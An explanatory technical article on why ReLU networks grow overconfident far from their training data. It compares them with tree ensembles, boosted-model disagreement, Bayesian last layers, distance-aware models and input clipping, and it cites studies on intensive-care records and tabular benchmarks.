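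Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every straight line from the origin. The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$:

1. Once $\alpha$ is large enough, $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and come back, and there are only finitely many to cross.
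2. In this last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, with weights $v_k$ and an offset $a_k$. For almost every $x$, a single class has the largest $v_k^\top x$.
3. The lead of that class over any other class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + a_k - a_j$. It grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax gives the leading class a probability that approaches 1.

In this argument, the logits grow because the input grows, not because training continues. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by 2 halves the largest logit's lead over the others, but that lead still grows with the input.

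The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large and that no two classes have identical weights in any region. With a single logit, the second condition means that the slope isn't zero. Hein and colleagues consider it very weak, but a slope can be close to zero, and then the confidence rises slowly. Take a network with the logit

$$\text{ReLU}(x+1) - 0.99\,\text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The network's prediction is 0.88 at $x=2$, 0.90 at $x=20$ and 0.999994 at $x=1{,}000$. If the weight of 0.99 were exactly 1, the prediction would stay at 0.88 for all larger $x$. The theorem gives the limit but not the distance at which confidence becomes extreme.

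To measure how far an input must be from the training data to get a confident prediction, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units. It doesn't directly cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together and so aren't piecewise linear. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) also leaves open whether its related results hold for GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that many transformers use.

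### Trees keep the prediction at the edge

A tree only compares features with fixed thresholds. Once a value has passed the highest threshold for its feature, increasing it further doesn't change the prediction. A sum or average of trees therefore predicts as if each feature were clipped to the range between its lowest and highest thresholds.

Compare a network whose logit is simply $x$ with a tree whose last leaf has a positive rate of 0.85 and covers everything above $x=1.5$:

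| Model | Prediction at $x=2$ | Prediction at $x=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.88 | 0.999999998 |
| Tree | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the true rate at $x=20$ is 0.5, the tree is overconfident by 35 percentage points and the network by 50. Their log losses differ much more, at 1.03 for the tree and 10.0 for the network, because the network's loss is 20 on half the cases. But if the trend continues and the true rate is 0.999, the tree is underconfident and has the higher loss, 0.16 compared with 0.02. Without labels from that region, calling either model overconfident requires an assumption about the outcomes there.

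The tree in the example predicts 0.85 at any distance from the training data, even if the base rate is only 2%. The prediction at the edge may also be close to certainty. A boosted model with a logit of 8 at the edge predicts 0.9997 everywhere beyond it, which is hardly better than the network's prediction.

Boosted trees can be more confident outside the training data than anywhere inside it. Suppose high blood pressure adds 2 to the logit and old age adds another 2, but no training patient has both. The highest predicted probability on the training data is 0.88, but a patient with both gets a logit of 4, which is a probability of 0.98.

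*Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared random forests and ReLU networks on five simulated two-class problems. All the training points lay in a square, and the unfamiliar test points lay in a band around it that reached five times as far from the centre. Average confidence in the band was close to 1 for both kinds of model. The table shows how well confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar points, measured by ROC-AUC. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the model was generally more confident on the unfamiliar points.

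| Problem | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian XOR | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Spiral | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Circle | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Sine waves | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Polynomials | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The networks were more confident outside the data on all five problems, while the forests were more confident there on only one. This agrees with the theory, but the problems had only two features and the study used forests rather than boosted trees.

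### Intensive-care records with impossible values

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested networks on real tabular data from two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 38,072 stays. The networks predicted death in hospital from 588 features. To imitate corrupted data, they chose one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and checked whether the model became less certain. They repeated this for 100 features.

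Most networks became more certain. Detection of the corrupted records got worse as the factor grew and fell well below chance, so these records generally looked more trustworthy than the originals. Temperature scaling, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all failed to prevent this.

Two kinds of network were exceptions and detected the corruption. One was an ensemble that keeps its members diverse by pulling each towards different random weights. It was slightly worse at predicting death than an ordinary ensemble. The other was a network with a probability distribution over all its weights. Its ROC-AUC for predicting death was only about 0.62, compared with about 0.84 for most other models, so it had probably learned too little to be confident. Two simple models of the inputs, which ignore the outcome, also detected the corruption.

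Ulmer and Cinà later explained these failures. They proved that scaling up a single feature is enough to drive a ReLU network towards certainty, provided that the feature affects every class's logit by a different amount in the outermost region. They also proved that the usual measures of uncertainty for ensembles and dropout approach fixed values. If each of ten networks becomes certain of some class, the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of networks that predict the most common class, which is 1 if all ten predict it and 0.7 if seven do. An ensemble is therefore uncertain far from the training data only if its networks predict different classes there.

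The proof can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis, because increasing the feature then never moves the input away from the boundary. It also doesn't apply to categorical features, which can't be increased indefinitely.

Ulmer and colleagues also removed groups of patients from the training data, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and tested whether each method could detect them as unfamiliar. Apart from newborns, almost every group went undetected by all the methods, including the models of the inputs. Most of these patients probably overlap with the training patients on many features, so the theorem about distant inputs has little bearing on them. The study included no tree models, so it doesn't show how boosted trees would have done on the same records.

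### Disagreement between boosted models

In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) looked for a way to make boosted trees detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained ten boosted models on the same table with different random noise. The labels force the models to agree only where there are training rows.

To measure disagreement, they used entropy, which for two classes is

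$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The entropy of a prediction is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The disagreement between models is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all ten models predict 0.9, the disagreement is zero. If five predict 0.95 and five predict 0.85, it is 0.014 nats, although the average prediction is still 0.9.

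The experiment used eight two-class datasets. The test rows were mixed with an equal number of rows from an unrelated dataset of songs or medical scans. The table shows the ROC-AUC for detecting the unrelated rows, either by low average confidence or by disagreement.

| Dataset | Boosted: confidence | Boosted: disagreement | Forest: confidence | Forest: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
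| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Click | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Internet | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| KDD-Appetency | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| KDD-Churn | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| KDD-Upselling | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Kick | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The boosted models' confidence was often little better than chance at identifying unfamiliar rows, but disagreement among the models worked well on most datasets. The forests' confidence was more informative than the boosted models' on seven of the eight datasets. That fits how the two kinds of model combine their trees, since a forest averages its trees' predictions, and disagreement about an unfamiliar row pulls that average towards 0.5.

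Disagreement between the models helps to flag a strange row, but averaging their predictions barely corrects its probability. Malinin and colleagues found in simulations that disagreement was far smaller than the uncertainty within each model, so it added very little to the total uncertainty. Someone who uses only the averaged probability would therefore miss most of the evidence that a row is strange. The foreign rows were also much stranger than an unusual patient's row would be, so the high scores may not carry over to subtler cases.

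Training ten models takes ten times as long as training one. A faster version compares the predictions of a single boosted model after different numbers of trees. These predictions are strongly correlated, and this version did worse on seven of the eight datasets, with an ROC-AUC between 0.67 and 0.93. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) applies the ten-model approach to ordered classes, such as ratings, with XGBoost and CatBoost.

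### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from its pretraining tables how outcomes behave beyond the observed range. If half the plausible processes approach a probability of 1 far away and the other half fall back to 0.5, the ideal prediction is the average, 0.75. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN's uncertainty as tightly linked to its synthetic pretraining data, which in later versions includes outliers and missing values. There is no reason to expect a model to handle distant inputs well if its pretraining data contained few of them, and no theorem like that of Hein and colleagues describes its predictions there.

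Direct tests have started to appear. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies a new detection method to TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets and compares it with 15 existing signals, including plain confidence. Half the datasets are ordinary tables, and half are embeddings of images or text. The main measure is the share of shifted inputs that a method detects when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. This measures how well users can identify unfamiliar inputs, not whether the predicted probabilities match the outcomes.

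### Uncertain weights in the last layer

One remedy for networks is to admit that the training data don't determine the weights exactly. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the trained network but replace the weights of its last layer with a normal distribution around their trained values. The prediction is then an average over this distribution. If $\phi$ is the input to the last layer, $\mu$ the trained weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance, the averaged prediction is approximately $\sigma(z)$, with

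$$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

Far from the data, $\phi$ grows in proportion to the distance. The numerator and the square root both grow at that rate, so $z$ levels off. The sign of $z$ never changes, so the predicted class stays the same. The table applies the formula to the network with logit $x$, treating its single weight as uncertain.

| Standard deviation of the weight | $x=2$ | $x=20$ | Limit |
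|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.999999998 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.999996 | 0.9999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The limit is below 1 whenever the weight is uncertain, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 it is too close to 1 to matter in practice. Weights usually become more certain with more training data, so the protection may be weakest for networks trained on large datasets. Widening the distribution by hand lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence near the data, where the original 0.88 may have been right. The theorems cover only two classes.

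*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses the remaining problem. In the formula above, the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance. The extension adds a variance term that grows with the cube of the distance, so the denominator outgrows the numerator and the prediction approaches 0.5.

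### Models that respond to distance

Another approach is to build the classifier from functions that fade with distance. In a radial basis function network, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2},$$

where the $x_l$ are the training inputs. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero and all the classes get the same probability, as Hein and colleagues proved. But equal probabilities may be a poor default. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, a prediction of 50% for every strange record would cause many false alarms.

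Dey and colleagues return to the base rate instead. Their method starts from a trained forest or ReLU network and keeps its regions, but replaces the constant or linear function in each occupied region with a bell-shaped Gaussian curve around the training rows there. This gives a density $f_k(x)$ for each class. With $P_k$ for the base rate of class $k$ and $c$ for a small constant, the prediction is

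$$\frac{(f_k(x)+c)\,P_k}{\sum_j (f_j(x)+c)\,P_j}.$$

Suppose class 1 has a base rate of 0.1 and the constant $c$ added to each class's density is 0.001. Where the densities are 1 for class 1 and 0.05 for class 0, the predicted probability of class 1 is 0.69. Far from the training data, both densities approach zero and only $c$ is left in each. The two constants then cancel, so the prediction falls to the base rate of 0.1.

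In the five simulations, the method raised the ROC-AUC for recognising unfamiliar points to between 0.97 and 0.99 for both forests and networks. It assumes that a distant input gives no evidence for any class, which isn't always true. A body temperature far above any in the training data is a reason to predict a higher risk of death rather than the average risk.

Training on artificial examples can also make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to give equal probabilities to noise images, including versions altered to provoke high confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on ordinary noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, without reducing its accuracy. But its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of object, was still 0.76. Scaling the noise up far enough also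 still produced near-certainty, as the theorem implies.

### Clipping the inputs

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which preprocessing can prevent. Clipping replaces every value beyond a chosen limit with that limit. A quantile transform replaces each value with its rank among the training values, so everything above the training maximum gets the same number. If the network in the example clips $x$ at 2, it predicts 0.88 at $x=20$, close to the tree's 0.85. Ordinary standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, sets no limit. Ulmer and colleagues used only standardisation, so the networks in their corruption test had no protection from extreme inputs.

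How a neural network extrapolates on tabular data depends partly on preprocessing. Clipping the inputs removes the network's main disadvantage against trees when a single value is extreme, but the network then cannot follow a real trend beyond the clipping limit, just as trees cannot follow one beyond their training data.

Clipping doesn't bound confidence tightly when many features are unusual at once. Each feature may be within its normal range while the combination is unlike any training row, and a network can still have large logits there. Hein and colleagues clipped the pixels of their scaled-up noise images back to the valid range, and the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. Images have far more features than most tables, so the effect could be much smaller on a table with ten columns.

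Clipping also hides errors. A blood pressure of 1,200 becomes identical to the highest legitimate value, so the two can't be distinguished by any later measure of uncertainty. Tree models have the same problem because both values fall beyond the last threshold. A range check on the raw values would catch the mistake for either kind of model.
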